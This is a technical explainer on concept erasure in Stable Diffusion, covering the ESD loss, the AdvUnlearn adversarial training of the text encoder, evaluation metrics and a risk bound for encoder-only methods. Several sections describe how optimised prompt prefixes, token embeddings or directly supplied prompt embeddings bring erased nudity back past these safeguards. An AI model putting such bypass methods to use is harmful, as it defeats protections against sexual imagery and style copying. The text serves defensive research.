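# Adversarial training of the text encoder for robust concept erasure in diffusion models

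## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and how a concept is erased from it

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. Developers train them on very large collections of pictures from the web that include pornography and the work of living artists, so the models learn to produce nudes and copy painters' styles. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it stops producing one chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular painter's style.

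Developers had first tried two other remedies, both of which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) criticized in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable code and weights, came with an output filter that users could easily disable. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which Gandikota and colleagues say took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the 4,703 prompts of the I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) test set, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reduced version 1.4's count to 134 by adjusting the finished model's weights in 1,000 small training steps.

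The I2P prompts were not written to defeat an erased model, however, and when someone does search for a prompt that brings the concept back, the search often succeeds. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which searches for such prompts during training and trains the model to resist them. It changes the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors, and leaves the network that makes the image unchanged. Whether the text encoder is the better place to intervene depends on what it passes to the image network.

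### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is still a common test bed for concept erasure. It consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. *HyperErase* (2026) builds on it, using 50 ESD-trained checkpoints per concept as training data.

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses the example prompt "a watercolor painting of an otter". A tokenizer splits the text into word pieces and pads the list to a fixed length. A lookup table then maps each piece to a vector called its token embedding. At this stage, the vector for "painting" is the same in every prompt.

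The text encoder passes the token embeddings through a stack of attention layers, which mix information between positions. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In CLIP's encoder, no position receives information from later ones. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later erasure method that also trains only the text encoder, illustrates the effect with "a nude woman in a forest". The encoder's output vectors for "woman" and "forest" contain information about "nude", so the concept is no longer confined to one vector.

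The text encoder outputs the prompt embedding, a sequence with one vector of 768 numbers per position. The denoiser receives the whole sequence, not pooled into a single vector, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model.

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. It works on a compressed form of the image, the latent. An autoencoder reduces each side by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Layer *i* computes

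$$Q = W_Q^{(i)}\,\varphi_i(x_t), \qquad K = W_K^{(i)}\,\tau(c), \qquad V = W_V^{(i)}\,\tau(c),$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi_i(x_t)$ stands for the U-Net's features of it, and $\tau(c)$ is the prompt embedding of prompt $c$. Each location in the latent gets a query (a row of Q), and each position in the prompt gets a key and a value (rows of K and V). The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds at that location. In Stable Diffusion 1.x the prompt has no other route into the picture.

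To train the denoiser, the developers added random noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of captioned images and had the network predict that noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)\|_2^2\,\right],$$

with $\theta$ for the network's weights. In 10% of cases they dropped the caption, so the network also learned a prediction for the empty prompt, $\epsilon(\emptyset)$. Generation makes use of both. At each step the sampler computes

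$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\emptyset) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\emptyset)],$$

which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, and removes some of the noise accordingly. This is classifier-free guidance. By default $\alpha$ is 7.5 and the sampler takes 50 steps, after which the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

Stable Diffusion's U-Net is about seven times the size of its text encoder, with 860 million parameters to the encoder's 123 million, according to the description published with the code (CompVis, *Stable Diffusion*). CompVis kept the encoder frozen while training the rest of the model, so the U-Net learned to work with CLIP's existing vectors. *LightFair* (2025) gives exact counts of 859,520,964 and 123,060,480 for version 1.5, which has the same architecture. SDXL, the 2023 successor, is larger in both parts, with 2.6 billion parameters in the U-Net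 and 817 million across two text encoders (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). Transformers have since replaced the U-Net as the usual backbone of diffusion models (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

### The ESD loss

Gandikota and colleagues start from a wish about probabilities. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of images under the original model and $P_\theta$ the distribution under the erased one. They want

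$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c|x)^{\eta}}.$$

An image $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bayes' rule gives $P_0(c|x) = P_0(x|c)\,P_0(c)/P_0(x)$. Put that in, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to $x$. The terms that do not depend on $x$ vanish, which leaves

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_0(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log P_0(x|c) - \nabla\log P_0(x)].$$

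A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of just such a gradient, up to a factor that depends only on the noise level. The factor is the same in every term, so noise predictions can stand in for the gradients. The right-hand side then becomes a target for the new model's prediction, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c) - \big(\epsilon_0(x_t|\emptyset) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(x_t|c) - \epsilon_0(x_t|\emptyset)]\big)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

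$\epsilon_0$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. At each training step, the model being trained produces a partly denoised latent for the prompt $c$. The frozen copy then makes two predictions on that latent, one with the prompt and one without. The optimiser adjusts the new weights to bring the trained model's prediction closer to the target. The method needs the name of the concept but no images.

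A real prediction for a 512-pixel image has 16,384 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the frozen model predicts $\epsilon_0(\emptyset) = (0.2, 0.1)$ for the empty prompt and $\epsilon_0(c) = (0.6, 0.3)$ for the concept. The concept's contribution is the difference, $(0.4, 0.2)$. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $(0.2, 0.1) - (0.4, 0.2) = (-0.2, -0.1)$, which is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as $\epsilon_0(c)$ but on the opposite side. Guidance then magnifies the reversal. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the original model's guided prediction is $(3.2, 1.6)$. If the trained model hits the target exactly and its empty-prompt prediction has not moved, its guided prediction is $(-2.8, -1.4)$, so naming the concept now steers the image away from it.

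ESD changes only the U-Net and has two variants, which tune different weights. ESD-x tunes the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the prompt's wording. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing artists' names. ESD-u tunes the rest of the U-Net, which suits nudity because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity. A larger $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. At $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

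Whole object classes proved harder to erase. Across ten classes, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but for churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. Some of the "erased" churches had only lost their crosses. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticises ESD for targeting only the named concept and not accounting for concepts close to it in meaning. ESD is still a standard baseline, for instance in *FlowErase-RL* (2026).

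### Why the concept comes back

The derivation of ESD starts from the distribution of all images, whatever the prompt, but the loss corrects the noise prediction only when the prompt is $c$. Tuning the ESD-u weights spreads this correction to other prompts, though the loss doesn't ensure that it reaches all of them. The U-Net accepts any sequence of vectors of the right shape, and for some sequences it may still predict noise much as the original model did when prompted with the concept.

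Attackers find an adversarial prompt by searching for such a sequence. Zhang and colleagues describe the search as a minimisation, in which small changes to the prompt bring the erased model's noise prediction as close as possible to the original model's prediction for the concept. When they attacked an ESD model that had unlearned nudity, it still produced nudity in 73.24% of cases.

Attacks can enter the pipeline at three levels. At the level of words, the attacker looks for word pieces from the model's ordinary vocabulary, and anyone can type the result into a text box. At the level of token embeddings, the attacker optimises the vectors at the input of the text encoder. The encoder still processes these vectors, but they can take values that match no word piece. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker a larger space to search, but it requires access to the model's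 internals.

An attacker with the weights can also pass a prompt embedding directly to the denoiser, bypassing the text encoder, so retraining the encoder cannot prevent this attack. Farashah and colleagues assume in their theory that the image depends on the prompt only through the encoder's output, so the theory does not cover directly supplied embeddings.

Four named tests recur in this literature, and all four go through the text encoder:

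- UnlearnDiffAtk puts a few optimised word pieces in front of a test prompt and needs no second model as a guide.
- P4D also searches for words, with a frozen, unerased model as its guide.
- Ring-A-Bell is a red-teaming tool whose ready-made prompts serve as a fixed test set.
- MMA supplies a second set of ready-made prompts, on which ESD does worse than on Ring-A-Bell's.

Farashah and colleagues also use P4D as a fixed prompt set, and they run Ring-A-Bell and MMA a second time in white-box form, with full access to the model under test. Fixed prompts optimised against a different model are an easier test than an attack run against the model itself. ESD fails on 71.27% of cases when Zhang and colleagues run P4D as an attack, but on 26.10% of the fixed P4D prompts in the tests by Farashah and colleagues. Differences in the two groups' test prompts and detector settings may account for part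 of the gap.

### ASR, FID and CLIP score

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked prompts whose image a classifier judges to contain the erased concept. For nudity the classifier is usually NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, and its errors affect the ASR. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that it reports male genitalia too often and checked those images by hand. The ASR also depends on the confidence threshold. Farashah and colleagues count detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, except on MMA, where they follow earlier work and use 0.45. A low ASR shows only that the attack tested, with the effort spent on it, rarely recovered the concept.

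ASR also doesn't measure whether the model can still generate images that match its prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, EraseDiff, another erasure method, reached an ASR of 2.11% on nudity, far below ESD's, because it produced much the same picture for every prompt.

Researchers therefore report two measures of quality beside it, both on harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a feature vector, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

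$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. EraseDiff's FID was 233.31, against 16.70 for the original model, so FID can detect a collapse of that size. It is much less reliable for small differences. Gandikota and colleagues measured 13.68 for their ESD-u model and 14.50 for the original, which would make the erased model the better one; they suspect this is because COCO contains no nudity. FID also depends heavily on the number of images. The same TEA encoder scores 13.96 on 5,000 images and 46.50 on 1,000, so values from different papers should not be ranked together. FID also compares whole sets of images, so a model could generate the wrong picture for every caption and still score well.

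The CLIP score covers that last case by measuring how closely CLIP's vector for an image agrees with its vector for the prompt. Higher is better. EraseDiff scores 0.180, compared with 0.311 for the original model. Near the top of the scale, the score is a weak indicator of quality. In the ESD experiments, for example, real photographs scored 0.1561 and Stable Diffusion's images scored 0.1592. When Podell and colleagues asked people to choose among the outputs of four models, SDXL without its refinement stage received 36.93% of the choices and Stable Diffusion 1.5 received 7.91%, but neither FID nor CLIP score reflected the improvement.

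## How AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, step by step

AdvUnlearn adapts adversarial training, a defence that researchers developed for image classifiers. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can fail once someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed training against such alterations. At every training step, the procedure searches for the small alteration that does most harm on the current picture, then adjusts the classifier's weights so that it labels the altered picture correctly. With an image $x$, its label $y$, an alteration $\delta$ of limited size and the classifier's loss $L$, the problem is

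$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

This is a zero-sum game in which an attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize a loss and a defender chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimize the same loss.

In adversarial training for concept erasure, the attacker changes a prompt instead of pixels, and the defender trains toward ESD's reversed noise prediction instead of a correct label. Chi-Pin Huang and colleagues had already used adversarial training in Receler, a 2023 method that trains small add-on modules inside the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues studied more generally when adversarial training helps an erased model and which part of the model it should be applied to.

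### Two losses instead of one

The problem that Zhang and colleagues pose has two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c^* = \arg\min_{\|c'-c\|_0\le m} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c').$$

Here $c$ is the prompt that names the concept, such as "nudity", and $c'$ is an altered version of it. The constraint allows at most $m$ altered word pieces. Zhang and colleagues also allow a second kind of alteration, a continuous change to the token embeddings, and this is the kind they use in training. The lower level is the inner attack, which looks for the altered prompt with the smallest attack loss:

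$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c') - \epsilon_0(x_t|c)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

The attack's loss is the gap between what the erased model predicts for the altered prompt and what the original model predicts for the plain concept. If the gap is zero, the erased model removes noise exactly as the original would when asked for nudity. The upper level, or outer update, changes the weights to lower the defender's loss $\ell_u$ on the prompt the attack found. That loss combines the ESD loss with a term that protects harmless images.

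In Madry's game the attacker would have to maximise $\ell_u$ itself, but Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a separate loss to minimise. In the earlier two-number example for ESD, the original model predicted $(0.6, 0.3)$ for the concept, and the ESD target was $(-0.2, -0.1)$. Suppose one altered prompt makes the erased model predict $(0.6, 0.3)$ and another makes it predict $(-1.0, -0.5)$. With the target held fixed, the ESD loss is 0.8 for both, so an attacker maximising it would have no reason to prefer either. But the first prompt restores the original prediction for nudity, while the second pushes the image even further from nudity than ESD intended. The attack loss is 0 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so training concentrates on prompts that bring the concept back. The attacker also gains nothing by spoiling harmless images, because the term that protects them appears only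 in the defender's loss.

The looser formulation makes the defender's gradient harder to compute. In a strict min-max problem, under standard conditions, the defender can find the attacker's best move, treat it as a constant and still compute the correct gradient. Changing the weights moves the attacker's optimum, but the defender can ignore this because a small shift in the attack from that optimum does not raise the shared loss. When the attacker and defender have different losses, the shift can raise or lower the defender's loss, so the correct gradient has to account for it. AdvUnlearn leaves this effect out and alternates between attacking and updating. This is a practical approximation to the two-level problem, with no guarantee of reaching its solution.

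### One iteration

Training starts with two copies of the original model. One stays frozen throughout and supplies the reference predictions. In the other, only the text encoder will change. Algorithm 1 of Zhang and colleagues then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random vector $\delta_0$ and place it in front of the token embeddings of the concept prompt.
2. Improve the vector in $K$ attack steps. Each step computes the attack loss and moves the vector in the direction that lowers it. The model's weights do not change during the attack.
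3. Compute the ESD loss on the attacked prompt, which consists of the finished vector $\delta_K$ followed by the concept's own words.
4. Draw a handful of harmless prompts and measure how far the trained model's noise predictions for them have moved from the original model's.
5. Add the two losses, with a weight $\gamma$ on the second, and update the text encoder to reduce the sum.

The next iteration discards the vector and draws a new one. A new search is needed anyway, because the update has changed the encoder and the old prefix may no longer work.

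In the first iteration the two copies are identical, so there is no erased concept to bring back. The plain word "nudity" already gives an attack loss of zero, and putting a random vector in front of it can only make the match worse. The attack becomes a meaningful test of the erasure only after the ESD loss has begun to change the encoder.

#### What the prefix can do

Zhang and colleagues write the attacked prompt as $c + \delta$, where the plus sign means that the optimised vector $\delta$ is placed in front of the concept prompt $c$, not added to it numerically. If the concept prompt is "nudity", the text encoder receives $\delta$ first and then the token embedding of "nudity". The vector doesn't have to match the embedding of any real token.

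The position matters because CLIP's encoder passes information only forwards. A vector at the end of the prompt could not alter the output for the word "nudity", but one at the front can alter the output for that word and every other position after the vector, including the padding. It cannot affect the marker that opens every prompt, which comes before the prefix.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other attacks during training, one replacing the concept's token embedding and one perturbing it, but the prefix attack produced the most robust model. This is probably because the prefix leaves the concept's name in the prompt, so the encoder must learn to suppress "nudity" in many different contexts that the search selected because they weaken the suppression.

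A single free vector is still a limited attack. It can match any one word piece, since the search could in principle reach every token embedding, but it cannot match every combination of several. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that Zhang and colleagues use for testing, puts five word pieces in front of a nudity prompt and three in front of a style or object prompt. The text after the prefix also differs between training and testing. In training it is always the concept's name, while the nudity tests use whole sentences from I2P, many of which may not mention nudity. The objective does not train the encoder on such sentences, so any robustness to attacks on them has to carry over from training against attacks on the concept's name.

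Zhang and colleagues made UnlearnDiffAtk their standard test because it uses a different loss from AdvUnlearn's inner attack. This also makes the comparison more demanding than a P4D test would, since P4D minimises the same loss as the inner attack and so resembles the attacks the encoder was trained against.

#### The one-step attack

Thirty attack steps for every update take time. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a fast variant with a single step, borrowed from the fast gradient sign method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014:

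$$\delta = \delta_0 - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c+\delta_0)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}$ gives, for each number in the vector, how fast the attack loss changes as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update uses a minus sign because this attacker minimises the loss, whereas attacks on classifiers maximise the loss and use a plus sign.

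Take a vector of two numbers that starts at $(0.01, -0.02)$, with a gradient of $(0.5, -0.3)$ and a step size of 0.001. The signs are $(+1, -1)$. Subtracting 0.001 times the signs gives

$$(0.01 - 0.001,\; -0.02 + 0.001) = (0.009, -0.019).$$

To a first approximation, the attack loss falls by $0.001 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.0008$. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size would have moved the vector to $(0.0095, -0.0197)$, a smaller change in both coordinates, especially the one with the smaller gradient. The sign step moves every coordinate by the same amount, however small its gradient, so a single evaluation moves the vector further.

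Zhang and colleagues describe the standard attack as gradient descent on the prefix, with 30 steps of size 0.001, but do not say whether each step uses only the sign of the gradient. If it does, no coordinate can move more than 0.03 from its random start within one iteration. The search would then explore only the neighbourhood of that start, and variety would come mostly from drawing a new start each time.

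#### The ESD loss on an attacked prompt

AdvUnlearn replaces $c$ with the attacked prompt $c^*$ in the ESD loss. Taken literally, the formula makes this replacement in both the trained model's prediction and the target. The frozen original model then also receives the adversarial prefix, and the target points away from whatever that model would draw for the prefix and the concept's name together. This works as intended if the original model draws nudity for the prompt. The attack doesn't guarantee that, because it optimises the prefix only against the trained encoder. The original model will probably still draw the concept in most cases, since the prompt still contains its name. Always computing the target from the plain concept prompt would remove this uncertainty.

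### How the gradient reaches the encoder

The loss compares noise predictions, which come out of the U-Net, but the weights that change are in the text encoder. To connect the two, write $\psi$ for the encoder's weights and $\tau_\psi(c)$ for its prompt embedding. The chain rule gives the gradient of one squared error as

$$\nabla_\psi \ell = 2\left(\frac{\partial \tau_\psi}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial \tau_\psi}\right)^{\!\top}(\epsilon - \text{target}).$$

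The rightmost factor in the formula is the error in the noise prediction. The middle factor carries this error back through the U-Net and gives the change in the prompt embedding that would reduce it. The gradient reaches the embedding through the keys and values of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net. The leftmost factor turns the change in the embedding into changes in the encoder's weights.

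The U-Net is frozen, so the optimiser does not change its weights. However, training the smaller text encoder still requires running the U-Net forwards and computing derivatives back through it.

The inner attack holds $\psi$ fixed and backpropagates the error along the same path, continuing one stage further through the encoder to the prefix vector at the input.

A toy model with one number at each stage illustrates both calculations. The prefix is $e = 0.5$. The encoder multiplies it by its only weight, $\psi = 0.4$, and outputs a prompt embedding of 0.2. The U-Net multiplies that embedding by a frozen weight of 2 and predicts 0.4. The original model predicts 0.6 for the concept, and the ESD target is $-0.2$.

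- For the attack, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is $2 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.4$. Multiplying by the U-Net's 2 and the encoder's 0.4 gives $-0.32$ at the prefix. A larger $e$ would lower the attack loss, so the attack increases $e$, and the prediction rises towards 0.6.
- For the update, the derivative is $2 \times (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2$. Multiplying by the U-Net's 2 and the prefix's 0.5 gives 1.2 at the encoder's weight. A gradient step with an exaggerated learning rate of 0.1 lowers $\psi$ from 0.4 to 0.28, and the prediction for the same prefix drops from 0.4 to 0.28.

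Training leaves the U-Net unchanged, so the trained model and the frozen copy can differ only in the prompt embeddings they pass to it. With $\eta = 1$, the ESD loss trains the encoder to produce an embedding for which this U-Net predicts $2\epsilon_0(\emptyset) - \epsilon_0(c^*)$. Such an embedding may not exist, because changing the encoder can only lead to predictions that the U-Net already makes for some input. ESD applied to the U-Net doesn't have this limit, since it can change the network until it produces the target prediction.

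The attack succeeds completely if the prefix makes the trained encoder output the prompt embedding that the original encoder gave for "nudity". Other embeddings also work if the U-Net responds to them in the same way.

### Why harmless prompts need a loss of their own

The ESD loss has no term for prompts unrelated to the concept. But all prompts share the encoder's weights, so an update that disables "nudity" also changes the output for "a photo of a dog". Some of this is unavoidable in CLIP because the start token has the same output vector regardless of the text that follows it. An update that changes this vector therefore changes it for every prompt.

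Adversarial training adds to the pressure, because the weights must now defeat a new prefix at every iteration instead of a single fixed prompt. Zhang and colleagues met the problem in their first attempt, which trained the U-Net against attacks with the ESD loss alone and raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. Their remedy came from work on classifiers, where extra unlabelled pictures had improved both accuracy and robustness. They added a set of harmless prompts, the retain set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}$, and a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on them:

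$$\ell_u(\theta, c^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c \sim \mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|\tilde c) - \epsilon_0(x_t|\tilde c)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

The retain prompts $\tilde c$ need no images, since the original model's prediction is the target. Suppose that for "a photo of a dog" the original model predicts $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the trained one has drifted to $(0.4, -0.1)$. The squared difference is 0.02, and with $\gamma = 0.3$ it adds 0.006 to the loss. At the start of training, the penalty and its gradient are both zero because the two models still agree. Once the trained model's prediction drifts, the penalty becomes positive, and doubling the drift quadruples it.

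A small $\gamma$ constrains the ESD loss less, so it can suppress the concept more, and a large one keeps harmless images closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues compared the ASR and CLIP scores of encoders trained with weights between 0 and 1, and chose 0.3 for nudity. They also use these measures to report the final result, so the nudity figures reflect some tuning to the evaluation.

#### Building the retain set

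The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". The class names come from an existing image collection, either ImageNet (a large set of labelled pictures) or COCO. Zhang and colleagues used COCO's names for the main nudity encoder.

Before training, AdvUnlearn uses a large language model such as GPT-4 to remove prompts related to the concept from the retain set. If a nudity eraser's retain set included "a photo of a bikini", for example, the original model might show a lot of bare skin for that prompt. The penalty would then hold the encoder to that behaviour while the ESD loss pushed against it, and an attacker could exploit whatever survived. Leaving out the filter made the trained encoder easier to attack, whether the retain prompts used class names from ImageNet or COCO.

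The instructions to the language model differ by concept. For an object, the model looks for prompts likely to produce that object or anything that goes by a synonym of its name. The search for nudity is broader because a picture can contain nudity even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The model looks for all prompts likely to lead to sensitive images, such as those that mention "attire with an emphasis on attractiveness" or specific body parts. The published instructions don't cover painting styles.

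Zhang and colleagues intend the 243 prompts to preserve the model's general behaviour, not to teach it particular objects. As evidence, they point to sample pictures for test prompts involving a toilet, Picasso and a cassette player, which they say are not in the retain set. A few pictures are weak evidence for that. FID and CLIP score use 10,000 images for 10,000 captions, but those captions come from COCO, which also supplied the object names for the nudity encoder. The scores therefore measure quality on everyday scenes with many of the kinds of objects that training protected. They are less informative about fantasy scenes or long descriptions. Painting is a particular gap when the concept to erase is Van Gogh's style. Every retain prompt asks for a photo, so no term in the loss directly protects the styles of other painters.

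Nothing directly protects the empty prompt either, although classifier-free guidance relies on it and it also passes through the text encoder. The retain loss can preserve the encoder's output for this prompt only indirectly, because the same weights also encode prompts such as "a photo of a dog".

### The settings

Zhang and colleagues train for 1,000 iterations. Each iteration runs 30 attack steps of size 0.001, computes one ESD loss with $\eta = 1$, and draws five prompts at random from the retain set. Over the whole run, the attack takes 30,000 steps and the encoder takes 1,000, and each retain prompt is drawn about 21 times on average. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

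The outer update is plain gradient descent in Algorithm 1, but the experiments use the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, which is 0.00001 here, so a weight that moved in the same direction for all 1,000 iterations would change by roughly 0.01. Robustness therefore has to come from small changes to many weights.

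Zhang and colleagues have released their code, and at least two third-party packages document versions of the method or its attack. eval-learn's *AdvUnlearn* covers the whole training procedure, while ramailotech's *UnlearnDiffAttack* covers only the search for the adversarial prefix. The default settings in both packages match the paper's for the attack's length and step size but differ elsewhere.

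| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | eval-learn | ramailotech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of each attack | New random vector | "latest" | "latest" |
| Attack steps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attack step size | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training iterations | 1,000 | 5 | Attack only |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Attack only |
| Retain prompts per iteration | 5 | 5 | Attack only |
| Retain weight | 0.3 or 0.5 | 1.0 | Attack only |
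| Use of the retain loss | Added to the ESD loss | Interleaved with it | Attack only |
| Warm-up before attacks | None | 1 iteration | Attack only |

The five iterations in eval-learn are for demonstration, and its documentation recommends more for serious use. The packages also differ in where the attack starts, with ramailotech offering "random" and "latest" as options. The second presumably continues from the prefix found in the previous iteration. The attack could then move the prefix much further over a run, because its steps would add up across iterations. But the encoder would be training against one slowly changing prefix, and it might learn to resist that prefix and similar ones while remaining vulnerable to others. Neither package provides a comparison of the two options.

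The two versions also apply the retain loss differently. Algorithm 1 adds it to the ESD loss and makes one update from the sum, an option eval-learn calls "reg" (regularisation). The package's default, "iter", interleaves retention with erasure. A weight of 1.0 under "iter" is not equivalent to $\gamma = 1$ in the formula, so the table's two columns cannot be used to compare how strongly each version protects harmless images. The warm-up period makes sense because the attack has nothing to recover at the start, although Algorithm 1 has no warm-up.

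The packages have the same attack settings, but this is only weak evidence that those settings match the published ones. The packages share the names of most options, including "prefix_k" and "per_k_words", so they probably descend from the same code. Both set "adv_prompt_num" to 1, but the option is described as the number of optimised tokens in ramailotech and as the number of adversarial prompts per step in eval-learn. Zhang and colleagues describe a single prefix token, which fits the first description. Training an encoder with a package's defaults therefore can't be relied on to reproduce the published results, and a difference in ASR between two "AdvUnlearn" encoders may come from the settings alone.

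## Theory: what changing only the text encoder can and cannot guarantee

Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder because they expected the smaller network to converge faster and hoped to reuse one trained encoder in several image models. They did not prove that changing the encoder limits what the model can draw. In 2026, Farashah and colleagues proved such a limit for TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), which trains the encoder to map prompts that ask for the concept to the same embeddings as safe prompts.

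### The bottleneck argument

The case for working on the encoder alone rests on its position as a bottleneck between prompt and image. It has three premises:

1. The prompt influences the image only through the prompt embedding.
2. After training, concept prompts produce the same embeddings as safe prompts.
3. The frozen denoiser does not draw the concept from the embeddings of safe prompts.

If all three hold, the denoiser cannot distinguish a request for nudity from a safe request, and it generates nudity for neither. The argument doesn't depend on how the denoiser works, so it applies to both transformers and U-Nets.

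The architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.x guarantees the first premise for typed prompts. Newer models have more than one text encoder, so the premise applies to all of them together. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three, and Farashah and colleagues train each with its own discriminator. If one encoder kept its original weights, the concept could still reach the denoiser through it.

Some inputs skip the text encoder. Image editing tools start from a user's picture instead of pure noise. *IP-Adapter* (2023) lets users prompt with a picture. The picture's features enter a frozen U-Net through separate cross-attention layers, so retraining the text encoder doesn't affect them. A token embedding learned from pictures passes through the encoder, but training may not have made the encoder map such a vector to a safe output.

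The second premise almost never holds exactly, because two different prompts nearly always produce different vectors. Training can only bring the vectors close together, and this may also move the embeddings of neighbouring concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimates how much concepts overlap in text space. It found that nine of ten concepts lay in overlapping regions in SDXL's CLIP encoders, while none of five concepts had measurable overlap in FLUX's T5 encoder. It is therefore probably harder to avoid affecting neighbouring concepts in some encoders than in others.

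Whether safe prompts lead to safe images depends on which prompts are chosen. "A woman taking a bath" contains no word for nudity, but Farashah and colleagues note that it is still correlated with nudity. Training also changes the embeddings of safe prompts, so an encoder could satisfy the second premise perfectly while making both kinds of prompt produce nudity.

### The risk bound

Farashah and colleagues' bound applies even when embeddings are only roughly alike. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the denoiser generates the concept from the prompt embedding $z$, averaged over random starting noise. Training doesn't change the denoiser, so $h$ stays the same. The concept risk of a set of prompts is the average of $h$ over their embeddings, written as $R_{\text{concept}}$ for concept prompts and $R_{\text{safe}}$ for safe ones.

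The H-divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of embeddings apart. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers $g$, it is

$$d_{\mathcal H} = 2\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{concept}}[g(z)=1]-\Pr_{\text{safe}}[g(z)=1]\Big|.$$

If the best classifier in the class flags 55% of concept embeddings and 50% of safe ones, the divergence is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. If it flags 95% and 5%, the divergence is 1.8. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2.

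The bound is

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}.$$

It requires $\mathcal{H}$ to contain every threshold classifier of the form "is $h(z)$ greater than $t$?", for $t$ from 0 up to 1.

The proof is short. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. The difference between the two risks is therefore

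$$R_{\text{concept}}-R_{\text{safe}}=\int_0^1\Big(\Pr_{\text{concept}}[h(z)>t]-\Pr_{\text{safe}}[h(z)>t]\Big)\,dt.$$

At each $t$, the bracket is the difference between the rates at which one threshold classifier gives a positive output on the two sets. That classifier belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, so this difference is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$. Integrating over an interval of length 1 gives the same bound.

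Suppose safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time. With a divergence of 0.1, concept prompts produce it at most $1\% + 5\% = 6\%$ of the time. With a divergence of 1.8, the limit is $1\% + 90\% = 91\%$, which is almost no guarantee.

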